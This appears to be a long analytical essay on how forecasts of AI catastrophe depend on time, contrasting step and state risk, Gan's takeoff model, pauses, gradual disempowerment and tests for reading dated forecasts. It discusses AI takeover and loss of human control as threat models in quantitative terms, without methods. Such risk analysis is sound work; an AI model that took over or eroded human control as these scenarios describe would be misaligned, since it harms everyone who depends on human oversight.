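Better defences could make the hazard fall. In the first row of the table, the hazard starts at 0.74% a year and halves every ten years. It adds up to about 0.107 over all time, which gives a risk per arrival of about 10%. Two thirds of the risk comes in the first twenty years, and hardly any comes after year 70. The resulting curve looks very much like that of a step risk with an uncertain lag.

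Extinction can still be certain if the hazard declines too slowly. Growiec and Prettner mention a survival probability of 1/t, which corresponds to a hazard rate of 1/t. This hazard falls towards zero, but so slowly that extinction is certain, even though the expected lifespan is infinite. They also describe a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which society lowers the hazard by spending part of its output on safety instead of consuming it. In that model, society can avoid extinction only if the share of output that people consume shrinks towards zero fast enough. This need not make people poor if total output grows even faster, but society would have to be willing to spend almost all of its output on safety.

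Gan estimates how long defence would take to catch up with capability. Without any safety research, the strongest model in his scenario would have about 57 times the permitted hazard, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If the developer used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of more than 17 months. That rate comes from judgments by the AI Futures Project. As Gan admits, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

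Slower development helps against a state risk only if people use the extra time well. In Gan's model, a pause stops the danger of creating stronger systems while it lasts, but existing systems remain dangerous. A year's delay without any safety research adds a year of exposure. If research in that year halves the hazard of every later system, the delay could prevent many times more risk than it adds.

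### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

Some accounts of AI catastrophe do not depend on a single dangerous arrival. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes that many smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken society until one further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, deepfakes, mass surveillance and unemployment have already weakened trust and institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

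This danger comes from the state that society is in, but the hazard isn't necessarily constant. The hazard of collapse is the rate of major shocks multiplied by the chance that a shock is fatal. The rate of shocks may stay roughly the same from year to year, but the chance that a shock is fatal is close to zero in a healthy society and high in a very fragile one. The curve therefore stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

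For example, suppose that one in ten arrivals starts an erosion that makes society dangerously fragile after exactly 25 years, and that fatal shocks then come at a rate of 5% a year. In the running example, the risk is zero until year 25, then 1.7% by year 35, 4.2% by year 45, 6.9% by year 70 and eventually 8%. A constant hazard that gave the same 6.9% by year 70 would put about 2.2% in the first 25 years. The erosion model puts none there, so a few decades without a catastrophe shouldn't reassure anyone who expects this kind of collapse.

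The arrival is also hard to date. The harms Kasirzadeh describes come from many AI systems, some no more advanced than today's, so the erosion might already have begun. F would then be 1 from the start, and all the uncertainty would be about the delay. Her graph of the build-up has no units on its time axis, and she says it doesn't predict when anything will happen.

It is also unclear how often such a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but it only weakly supports the claim that the world couldn't recover. Collapse could therefore be quite likely even if the risk of an existential catastrophe is low.

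*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of control that needs no final shock. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI does the work instead, most of that income goes elsewhere, and people lose much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also depends less on its citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues do now.

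The losses can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. A government could tax those companies and share the proceeds, but citizens would then depend for their income on a government they had less power over. This feedback is a reason to expect the process to speed up and become harder to reverse.

Here too a constant hazard is a poor description, because the loss of influence takes time and the main uncertainty is how long. If it took anywhere between 20 and 60 years to become irreversible, G would be zero for 20 years and then rise over the next 40. As before, the delay also depends on whether the catastrophe is lost control or extinction. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain rich and may get richer while they lose their share of power. In the extreme version, they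 can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. People might not notice the year in which control became impossible to recover.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and respond by forming movements, changing laws and sometimes refusing to use a technology, so the process could slow, reverse or differ between countries. The objection is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose graph includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, and argue that competition would put companies and countries that tried to keep humans in charge at a disadvantage.

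Jedlička is right, however, that neither account shows that resistance would fail. If resistance succeeds in some futures, the hazard in those futures falls before the point of no return, and the cumulative curve levels off below the probability of arrival. Resistance might also be dangerous. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology exists. Any resulting catastrophe would come before arrival, so a delay function that starts at arrival can't represent it.

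## Models that contain both kinds of risk

A state risk after arrival need not last forever. Researchers might find a reliable way to align the systems, or governments might agree to take them out of use. To allow for this, suppose that after arrival the catastrophe comes at a constant hazard rate λ and the danger ends for good at a constant rate μ, whichever happens first. The delay function is then

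G(u) = λ / (λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)u))

The fraction λ / (λ + μ) is the risk per arrival, p, because it is the share of cases in which catastrophe comes first. The bracket is the chance that the dangerous period has ended, by catastrophe or safely, within u years. The period lasts 1 / (λ + μ) years on average. With a hazard of 2% a year and an ending rate of 18% a year, that average is five years and p is 10%. Catastrophe happens within one year of arrival in 1.8% of cases and within five years in 6.3%.

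Raising or lowering both rates in the same proportion changes the length of the dangerous period but not p. The table shows this for the running example, with p at 10%. The last row has the same hazard as the row above it, but the dangerous period never ends.

| Average length of the danger | Hazard per year | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 50 | By year 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
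| Zero (pure step) | – | 4.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 year | 10% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 10 years | 1% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 6.1% | 7.9% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 50 years | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Lasts until catastrophe | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 6.9% | 13.8% | 80% |

If the dangerous period lasts one year, the annual risk curve looks like that of a step risk. The risk is 0.3% in the first year, 0.6% in the second and 0.7% in the third, then stays close to the step risk's 0.8% until arrivals stop. With a dangerous period of fifty years, the curve looks like that of a state risk, and for the first twenty years it is almost the same as the curve for a danger that never ends. We could therefore learn very little from a forecast for the 2040s about whether the forecaster expects the danger to end.

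Step risk and state risk are therefore two ends of one scale, which measures how long the danger lasts compared with the gaps between the dates in the forecast. A ten-year danger is close to a step in a forecast that compares 2100 with 2200, but not in one that compares 2030 with 2035.

The total risk depends on the ratio of the two rates. In the fifty-year row, doubling the ending rate while the hazard stays at 0.2% a year would lower p from 10% to 5.3%. Work that makes the danger end sooner therefore lowers the total risk, even if it doesn't make the systems safer in the meantime.

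A forecaster can also believe in both an immediate danger and a lasting one. Suppose that 5% of arrivals cause a catastrophe at once and another 5% do so during a period that lasts fifty years on average. The cumulative risk in the running example is then 4.4% by year 10, almost all of it from the immediate danger, and 7.4% by year 100.

### State hazard and step hazard in one equation

This model treats arrival as a single event. Gan puts state hazard and step hazard into one equation, with capability rising continuously. Gan writes capability as F, but that letter already stands for the probability of arrival, so call it z:

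hazard rate = [h(z) + k(z) × dz/dt] × e^(−S)

Capability z runs from 0 to 1 over what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period. The period starts with the Automated Coder, the AI that automates software engineering, and ends when AI outdoes top human experts. The state hazard, h(z), is the danger per month of having a model of capability z in the world. The step hazard, k(z), is the danger per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by dz/dt, the pace of progress, gives the danger per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which Gan measures by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both hazards.

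Suppose the current model has a state hazard of 0.02 a month. The step hazard is 0.5 per unit of capability, and capability rises by 0.04 units a month, which adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 a month. The total hazard is 0.04 a month with no safety knowledge (S = 0) and 0.02 a month when S is 0.69.

The effect of speed is easiest to see with S at zero. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives

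cumulative hazard = ∫ h dt + ∫ k dz

The state part is a sum over time, and the step part is a sum over capability. If progress slows, the world spends more months at each level of capability, so the state part grows. The step part stays the same because developers still pass through every level.

Suppose the state and step parts of the cumulative hazard are each 0.2 at full speed. The total is then 0.4, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. At half speed, the state part doubles to 0.4 and the step part stays at 0.2, so the probability rises to 45%. At double speed, it falls to 26%. Even at unlimited speed, it would be 18%, because the step part remains.

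So slowing down is harmful if nobody uses the extra time. Safety research can make the slower path safer, but in this example it has to be very productive. Suppose the full-speed path takes two years, both parts of the risk build up evenly, and research lowers the hazard by a fixed percentage each year. If research cuts the hazard by 25% a year, the probability of catastrophe is 26% at full speed and 30% at half speed. If it cuts the hazard by 50% a year, the probability is 19.5% at full speed and 18.4% at half speed, so the slower path is slightly safer. The two speeds are equally dangerous when research cuts the hazard by about 42% a year.

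The example is unfavourable to slowing down because its early systems are as dangerous as its late ones. If the early systems are much safer, spending more time with them adds little risk, and the knowledge gained protects people later, when the systems are more dangerous.

### A risk per step that looks like a risk per year

If capability rises at a steady pace, a step hazard produces the same curve as a constant state hazard. Suppose each new generation of models carries a hazard of 0.005 and developers release two generations a year. The hazard is then 0.01 a year for as long as that pace continues. Someone who believes all the danger lies in creating new models, and none in using existing ones, would therefore publish the curve of a state risk.

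The two beliefs imply different risks only when the pace of new generations changes. If developers stopped at the current generation, the step hazard would fall to zero, while a state hazard would stay at 0.01 a year. If they released four generations a year, the step hazard would double to 0.02 a year, but the total risk from the next twenty generations would still be 9.5%, spread over five years instead of ten.

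Forecasters who assume that progress continues as usual can't separate these cases, however many dates they cover. They would also have to say what happens to the risk if progress stops.

### The AI Futures Project's example

Gan's numerical scenario takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. One proposal is the monthly cap on each company's existential risk, with the risk estimated by third-party assessors. *How to pace the US frontier* illustrates the cap by supposing that a full-speed takeoff period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, which the cap could reduce to about 40%. It offers these numbers only "for the sake of example" and stresses how uncertain takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment are.

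With three leading companies, the AI Futures Project calculates an average risk limit of roughly 1% per company per month. A 40% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which three companies at 0.01 a month each would reach in 17 months. But the proposal also estimates that the United States could delay for about a year before China caught up. If takeoff lasted 30 months instead of 18, the average would have to be nearer 0.6%. The proposal allows a higher limit in some months because the early part of takeoff might carry less risk than the later part.

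Gan uses these judgments to estimate how the hazard changes over time. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that AI speeds up its own development, so capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast. He puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the upper half of the capability range, which developers cross in the last three months. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 when takeoff begins to 1.20 when it ends, a level that would give a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

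The probability of catastrophe on this path is about 15% by the end of the first year, 29% after fifteen months and 75% after eighteen. The timing would be much the same if the total risk were lower. If the risk over the whole takeoff period were 10%, only about 1.2 percentage points of it would come in the first year.

In the running example, with the Automated Coder as the arrival, Gan's scenario gives an annual risk of 0.4% in the first year, 4.3% in the second and 6% from the third to the tenth. A pure step with p at 75% would give 6% in all ten years. Half of the hazard in Gan's scenario is state hazard, but the dangerous state lasts only eighteen months, so the result is almost a step with a lag of a little over a year.

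That half is also an assumption. Gan chose h and k so that they contribute equally at every moment of the full-speed path, but a different split would have given the same full-speed curve. The split matters only if the speed changes, so we couldn't infer the effect of slowing down even from a perfect record of the risk at full speed.

The shape of the curve depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives median forecasts of its length ranging from 9 to 18 months, with 90th percentiles ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A fifteen-year takeoff would spread the danger over so many years that it would look like a state risk on a yearly chart.

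The curve also depends on whether the danger ends when takeoff does. Gan's main scenario assumes that it does, for example because an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control can help align its successors. In a variant, a quarter of the cumulative hazard comes after takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is about 65% by the end of takeoff and later rises to 75%, with the remaining hazard halving roughly every eight months. This adds a short tail to the curve, but most of the risk still comes within two or three years of the Automated Coder.

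### When slowing down helps

Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from the 40% risk in the AI Futures Project's example. He treats the cap as equivalent to a twelve-month pause at the start of takeoff, and calculates how productive research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. A month of research at the usual level, 5% of computing power, would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Because he fitted the productivity to a judgment that pacing works, his finding that pauses work well is partly assumed.

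The method for valuing a pause is still useful, because it works for any productivity. An extra month of research protects people against all the hazard still ahead, but it also exposes them to the current model for a month longer:

net hazard saved per month = m × A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard during a pause. At the start of takeoff, the value of a month's pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. That pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The value falls as takeoff proceeds, because less hazard remains ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep running. It turns negative shortly before month 16, after which a pause raises the probability of catastrophe.

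The probability of catastrophe depends much more on how productive safety research is than on the exact rule for allocating computing power. One of Gan's rules cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 7.7%, raises safety research from 5% to 25%, and lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 30. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 16% if safety research is as productive as he assumes, but raises it to about 80% if safety research achieves nothing.

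A pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing while developers wait, so they pass through the later and more dangerous levels faster once they resume. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard during the wait and subtracts 0.20 afterwards. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, but a pause that begins in month 15 raises the probability by almost eight points.

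This result is fragile because it assumes that creating a model is equally dangerous whether developers do it quickly or slowly. The AI Futures Project worries that speed could add danger. If an international agreement collapsed, computing power that companies had left unused under it could cause a very fast takeoff.

The AI Futures Project and Gan also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late in takeoff, when the risk of going too fast is higher and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the beginning. Much of the disagreement is about how safety research changes as AI improves. If research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best twelve-month pause starts in month 9. The productivity increase alone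 leaves the best start at the beginning, and the loss of knowledge alone moves it only to month 2.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

Slower progress looks even worse if most of the danger comes from the time people spend at a hazardous level of technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies this for civilization as a whole, including nuclear and biological weapons. It treats state risk separately from transition risk, the paper's term for step risk.

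With state risk alone, they conclude that faster growth usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because the world spends less time at each level. Faster growth can also bring a safer period forward, because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. However, it increases the danger in the short run. According to Goff (2025), who summarises the paper, acceleration can even lower civilization's life expectancy while it lowers long-term risk. This is possible because life expectancy depends on when a catastrophe comes as well as on how likely it is.

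In the model of a danger that ends, this kind of acceleration raises μ. Faster progress lowers p if it ends the dangerous period sooner without changing the hazard, but not if it mostly makes the systems more dangerous. Whether further AI progress would raise μ or λ more is an empirical question that can't be settled with a general model of growth.

With transition risk, by contrast, merely doing the same risky experiments sooner leaves the cumulative risk unchanged, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The step part of Gan's model likewise doesn't depend on speed. Permanent stagnation would lower the risk, since people would never do the most advanced experiments. Faster growth raises it if doing twice as many experiments a year makes each year more than twice as dangerous.

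In the earlier example, the state part and the step part are 0.2 each, which gives a total of 0.4 and a 33% probability of catastrophe. If the step hazard per month rises with the square of the speed, crossing the same range at half speed halves the step part to 0.1 and doubles the state part to 0.4. Crossing it at double speed doubles the step part to 0.4 and halves the state part to 0.1. The total is 0.5 in both cases, which raises the probability of catastrophe to 39%.

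If the state part were only 0.05, half speed would be best. The smaller the state part, the slower the best speed, but it reaches zero only when there is no state risk. This fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion, in the December 2025 version of their paper, that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". For AI, this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the best rate could be positive and still far below the current one.

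### Waiting for a safer launch

In some models the two kinds of risk come one after the other. People live with a state risk until they launch superintelligence, and the launch itself is a step risk. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* has this form. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch in this model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

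The rule follows from the chance of surviving both dangers. If the background hazard is b a year and a launch after T years carries a risk p(T), that chance is e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T)). It is highest when 1 − p(T) is growing at a proportional rate of b a year. Suppose the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is after about 33 years, when the launch risk is 2%. Doubling the background hazard brings the best time forward to about 19 years, when the launch risk is almost 4%. In either case, the curve is nearly flat until the launch and then jumps.

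In Bostrom's own paper, the background danger is ordinary death from age and disease, and he counts only the interests of people alive today. He supposes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the risk of catastrophe. This holds for any risk below 97%. The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the value of the extra years to existing people, so it isn't evidence about how large the risk is. Someone who cared mainly about future generations would accept much less risk.

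Ordinary deaths also don't count as a catastrophe, so R(t) doesn't include them. Bostrom's basic model therefore gives the risk curve of a pure step, with p falling over time, even though it contains two kinds of danger. Ordinary deaths affect only the choice of launch date.

Bostrom's later versions add a delay between AGI becoming available and its full launch. Safety research makes moderate progress before AGI, because nobody can yet study the real system. Once AGI is available, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, moderate again for several years, and finally very slow. For this reason, Bostrom often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing, in many cases for some months or a few years. Such a plan would bring arrival forward, lengthen the lag and lower p. A forecaster who expected it would predict that catastrophe is less likely, and would come later,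 than the arrival date alone suggests.

A pause after AGI might itself be dangerous. Bostrom mentions that near-AGI systems could spread bioweapons, control swarms of drones or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a war, and that a pause would prolong the exposure. AI would then again pose a state risk between arrival and launch. Suppose this state risk is 2% a year, and that the launch risk is 20% at first, 10% after one year, 8% after two and 7.5% after three. The total risk is 20% for an immediate launch, 11.8% after one year of waiting, 11.6% after two and 12.9% after three. Nearly all the reduction comes from the first year, and a third year raises the total risk again.

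## How to tell from dated forecasts which assumption lies behind them

Forecasters who publish dated probabilities of catastrophe rarely say which of these models they have in mind, so readers have to infer it from two or three points on a curve. Five tests can help. The first four use the cumulative risk, R, and the cumulative probability of arrival, F, at two or more dates. The fifth uses forecasts of what happens after arrival. The tests work best when one person gives all the numbers on the same day and "arrival" means the first system capable of causing the catastrophe in question. Published forecasts often don't meet these conditions, and the tests can then mislead.

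In the running example, the task is to tell a step risk of 10% per arrival from a state risk of 0.16% a year.

### Test 1: Find the average hazard between two dates

If a forecaster gives a cumulative risk of R₁ by date t₁ and R₂ by date t₂, the average hazard rate between the dates is

−ln[(1 − R₂) / (1 − R₁)] / (t₂ − t₁)

The fraction is the chance of surviving until t₂ given survival until t₁. Its negative logarithm is the cumulative hazard between those dates, and dividing that by the number of years between them gives the average annual hazard. For example, a risk of 4% by year 5 and 8% by year 10 gives a fraction of 0.92 / 0.96, a cumulative hazard of 0.043 and an average hazard of 0.85% a year.

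| Period | Average hazard per year, step risk | Average hazard per year, state risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years 0–5 | 0.82% | 0.03% |
| Years 5–10 | 0.85% | 0.10% |
| Years 10–20 | 0 | 0.13% |
| Years 20–70 | 0 | 0.13% |

The hazard rises over the first ten years in both columns, so forecasts for two early dates are of very little help in telling which assumption lies behind them. The columns differ in shape only after arrivals have stopped.

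The state-risk column never reaches 0.16% because its averages include futures without dangerous AI. With an arrival forecast, we can correct for this by dividing the yearly growth in R by the period's average of F − R, the share of futures still exposed to the danger. Between years 10 and 20, the state risk grows by 0.126 percentage points a year and F − R averages about 79%, which gives 0.16% a year. Every other period in the table gives the same result. For the step risk, the same calculation gives 4.4% a year for the first five years, 1.5% for the next five and zero after that. A forecaster who believes in a constant hazard should therefore get roughly the same result for every period.

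Rounding can spoil the calculation when the risks are small. Suppose someone gives 1% by 2040 and 2% by 2050, both rounded to the nearest whole percent. The average hazard for the 2040s could then be anything from zero to 0.2% a year, which is compatible with either assumption.

Forecasters may also pay too little attention to the date. The psychologist Barbara Mellers asked some people how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and others how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave 15% and 24%. If we treat the ordinary forecasters' answers as two points on one curve, the hazard is 0.51 for the first three months and 0.017 for the next three. It is more likely that these people judged how shaky the regime was and ignored the deadline than that they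 expected a sudden early danger. Someone who gives 10% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 might also be ignoring the dates.

### Test 2: Divide the risk by the probability of arrival

For a step risk, the probability of catastrophe by date t is R(t) = p F(t), where F(t) is the probability that the AI has arrived by then and p is the probability that its arrival causes a catastrophe. The ratio R(t)/F(t) is therefore the same at every date. For a state risk the ratio rises over time, because at later dates the AI has, on average, been around for longer.

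| Year | Probability of arrival | Ratio, step risk | Ratio, state risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 80% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 70 | 80% | 10% | 9.9% |

A ratio at a single date is useless for this purpose. At year 70 it is about 10% under both assumptions.

A rising ratio can also come from a step risk with a lag, as in the earlier two-year example, or from a step risk whose p is higher for later arrivals. If p is 5% for arrivals in the first five years and 15% for arrivals in the next five, the ratio doubles from 5% to 10% between years 5 and 10. In both cases the ratio then stays at 10%, whereas under a state risk it would keep rising, so a forecast for a later date can help distinguish them.

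A falling ratio usually means that p falls with the arrival date, as McAleese expects. It can also occur under a constant hazard if much of the arrival probability is concentrated in a short period. Suppose dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving today and a 70% chance of arriving in exactly ten years, with a hazard of 1% a year after it arrives. The ratio climbs to 9.5% just before year 10, then drops to 1.2% because most of the arrival probability now belongs to AI that has only just arrived.

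The most common problem is probably that the two questions describe different systems. Suppose the arrival question describes a system more powerful than the catastrophe requires, which always arrives four years after the first dangerous one. In the running example, the step-risk forecaster's ratio is then 50% at year 5, 17% at year 10 and 10% from year 14. The state-risk forecaster's ratio is 2.0%, 1.3% and 1.4% at the same dates, which could be mistaken for a small step risk. If the arrival question instead describes a system too weak to cause the catastrophe, the ratio starts too low and rises as stronger systems follow, so a step risk looks like a state risk.

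### Test 3: Look for growth after arrivals have stopped

Without a lag, a step risk can grow only through new arrivals, so the cumulative risk R can rise between two dates by no more than the probability of arrival does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance of arrival by 2060 and 98% by 2100, and a 6% risk of catastrophe by 2060 and 12% by 2100. The risk rises by six percentage points, but a pure step risk could rise by at most three, even if every arrival after 2060 led to catastrophe.

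If the risk by 2100 were 8% instead, a pure step would be possible only if p were about 67% for late arrivals and 6% for earlier ones. A forecaster who believed p differed that much would presumably have said so.

This test works once F has stopped rising, even if arrival isn't nearly certain. In the running example, F stops rising at 80%. After year 10 the step risk stays the same, while the state risk grows by another seven percentage points by year 70.

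Late growth can have other causes. Extinction may come decades after the loss of control that made it inevitable. A second, more dangerous capability may arrive long after the one in the arrival question. The risk question may also cover more than AI. A forecast of human extinction from any cause should keep rising slowly whatever the forecaster thinks of AI.

A flat curve counts against a danger that lasts forever, but a state risk that ends within a few years of arrival would also produce one. The curve also can't show what happens after the last date in the forecast.

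Medical statisticians have a similar problem with "cure models", which assume that some patients can never relapse. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 patients, all of whom could relapse, with a hazard that rose and fell in waves. When follow-up ended between times 2 and 3, the survival curves levelled off at 55–60%, and the standard tests supported both a permanent plateau and a long enough follow-up. When follow-up ended between times 6 and 7, the curves levelled off at about 25%. In both cases, follow-up happened to end when the hazard was close to zero. A forecaster who expects AI to erode society for 25 years before any collapse would likewise publish a flat curve for the first decades.

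### Test 4: Compare forecasts from before and after a change in arrival dates

Many forecasters have changed their minds about when dangerous AI will arrive. Comparing their risk forecasts for a fixed date before and after the change can show which assumption lies behind them.

Suppose that the 80% chance of arrival in the running example is now spread over the next five years instead of ten.

| Risk by | Step risk, before and after | State risk, before and after |
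|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 4% → 8% | 0.16% → 0.32% |
| Year 10 | 8% → 8% | 0.64% → 0.95% |
| Year 20 | 8% → 8% | 1.9% → 2.2% |
| Year 70 | 8% → 8% | 7.9% → 8.2% |

The risk by year 5 doubles in both columns, so a forecast for an early date can't show which assumption lies behind it. By year 10, all the arrivals have happened under either timetable, so the step risk is unchanged, but the state risk is 50% higher because the systems have existed for longer. The two and a half extra years matter less at later dates, raising the state risk by 16% at year 20 and by only 4% at year 70. This test therefore works best on forecasts for a date soon after the forecaster expects arrivals to end, and less well on the far more common forecasts for 2100.

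The probability of arrival by the chosen date should also be about the same before and after the change. If it rose from 80% to 90%, the risk would rise by an eighth even if it were pure step risk.

A change in p can easily hide the pattern. People who believe safety research needs time should raise p when arrival moves closer. If p goes from 10% to 12% in the running example, the step risk by year 20 rises from 8% to 9.6%, a bigger proportional increase than in the state risk. The news that moved the arrival date may also affect p, for example if it concerns a new training method that makes AI harder to understand. A lag can also hide the pattern. With a two-year lag, the step risk by year 10 rises from 6.4% to 8%.

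The opposite error comes from outdated estimates. A forecaster might revise an arrival date every few months but leave a three-year-old estimate of the risk by 2100 untouched. That estimate is unchanged only because the forecaster hasn't reconsidered it, so it isn't evidence of a step risk.

### Test 5: Use forecasts that start the clock at arrival

The most direct test is to ask the forecaster how likely a catastrophe is within, say, one, ten or fifty years of arrival. These probabilities are values of the delay function, G, so they don't depend on the arrival date. The step risk of 10% gives 10% at all three points, while the state risk of 0.16% a year gives 0.16%, 1.6% and 7.7%.

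Telling the two assumptions apart requires at least two such values. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked for G(5) in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, and the combined forecast was 2% in October 2025. This fits both a step risk of 2% and a constant hazard of 0.4% a year. Over longer periods, the step risk would stay at 2%, while the constant hazard would give a probability of 4% within ten years and 18% within fifty.

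Some conditional forecasts instead give the risk by *date* of arrival. In Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), the forecast falls from 50% for an arrival in the late 2020s to 15% for one after 2060. Such forecasts help correct the earlier tests by showing how p varies with the arrival date, but they don't show how long after arrival the catastrophe comes.

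Forecasts of the risk from AI arriving in different years can also be misleading if they count only catastrophes before a fixed date. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.16% a year and the question closes in 2100. An AI that arrives in 2035 has 65 years to cause a catastrophe, so the risk is 9.9%. One that arrives in 2080 has 20 years, so the risk is 3.1%. Later systems would look much safer, even though the annual hazard is the same for both.

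The other problems remain, because a step with a lag still gives a low G(1) and a higher G(10), as does a definition of arrival that is too weak. A forecaster may also give a different G for AGI that arrives by 2028 than for arrival in general, because arrival that early would mean that progress had been very fast and that the methods were probably close to current ones.

### Medians across different people

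Group forecasts are usually reported as medians, which can show a pattern that no member of the group believes in. The three forecasters in the next table all believe in a pure step but disagree about its size and date.

| Forecaster | Risk per arrival | Arrival by year 10 | Arrival by year 30 | Risk by year 10 | Risk by year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 80% | 1% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
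| C | 2% | 80% | 95% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Median | 20% | 50% | 90% | 1.6% | 18% |

Dividing the median risk by the median probability of arrival gives 3.2% at year 10 and 20% at year 30. We would expect a steep rise like this from a state risk, but this one occurs because the median risk is C's number at year 10 and B's at year 30, while the median probability of arrival is B's at both dates.

A median can also hide growth in some forecasters' estimates. If three people out of five give 1% for both 2050 and 2100, the median is 1% for both dates, even if the other two give 5% for 2050 and 20% for 2100.

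There are good reasons to use medians when combining experts' forecasts of one quantity, but they don't make the ratio of two separate medians meaningful. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) proposes taking the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each fixed value, which for a forecast means at each date. The paper shows that the result is better calibrated than an average when the experts are independent and well calibrated themselves.

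Averaging the forecasts also misleads. The average risk of A, B and C is 4.2% at year 10 and 20% at year 30, and dividing by the average probability of arrival gives 9.5% and 23%. Early arrivals in the averaged forecast come mostly from C, who thinks they are nearly harmless, and later ones come increasingly from A, who thinks they are very dangerous. The group's forecast therefore resembles that of one person who thinks p rises with the arrival date. Calculating each person's ratio first and then taking the median avoids this problem and gives 20% at both dates, but it can be done only if the organisers publish individual answers.

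### Two beliefs with the same curve

Even if we had one person's exact forecasts for every date, with arrival defined correctly, we couldn't always tell which assumption lay behind them, because two quite different beliefs could produce identical numbers.

Ana thinks that one arrival in ten produces systems that are permanently dangerous, with a hazard of 20% a year, and that the other nine produce systems that are harmless. Her delay function is

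G(u) = 0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.2u))

Ben thinks that every arrival produces dangerous systems, with a hazard of only 2% a year, and that the danger ends for good at a rate of 18% a year. The formula for a danger that ends gives

G(u) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) × (1 − e^(−(0.02 + 0.18)u)) = 0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.2u))

These are the same function. R(t) depends only on f and G, so Ana and Ben will agree on the risk by every calendar date if they agree on when arrival will happen. All five tests give the same results for both of them.

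Out of 1,000 arrivals, Ana and Ben both expect 63 to have led to catastrophe after five years. Ana thinks that 37 of the other 937 still have dangerous systems, each with a hazard of 20% a year, while Ben thinks that 368 do, each with a hazard of 2% a year. Both should therefore expect about 7.4 catastrophes a year at that point, which makes the average hazard for the survivors 0.8% a year, down from 2% at the start. Ana thinks the average has fallen because most of the dangerous cases have already ended in catastrophe, whereas Ben thinks it has fallen because people have made most of the systems safe.

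Someone who believes in step risk could publish the same curve. It follows if the system's arrival makes catastrophe inevitable in 10% of cases, and the catastrophe then takes five years on average to happen, with a constant chance each year. Ana might even accept this as a description of her own view, because she thinks everything depends on which kind of system arrives. Whether to call the risk "state risk" or "step risk" may then be partly a matter of taste.

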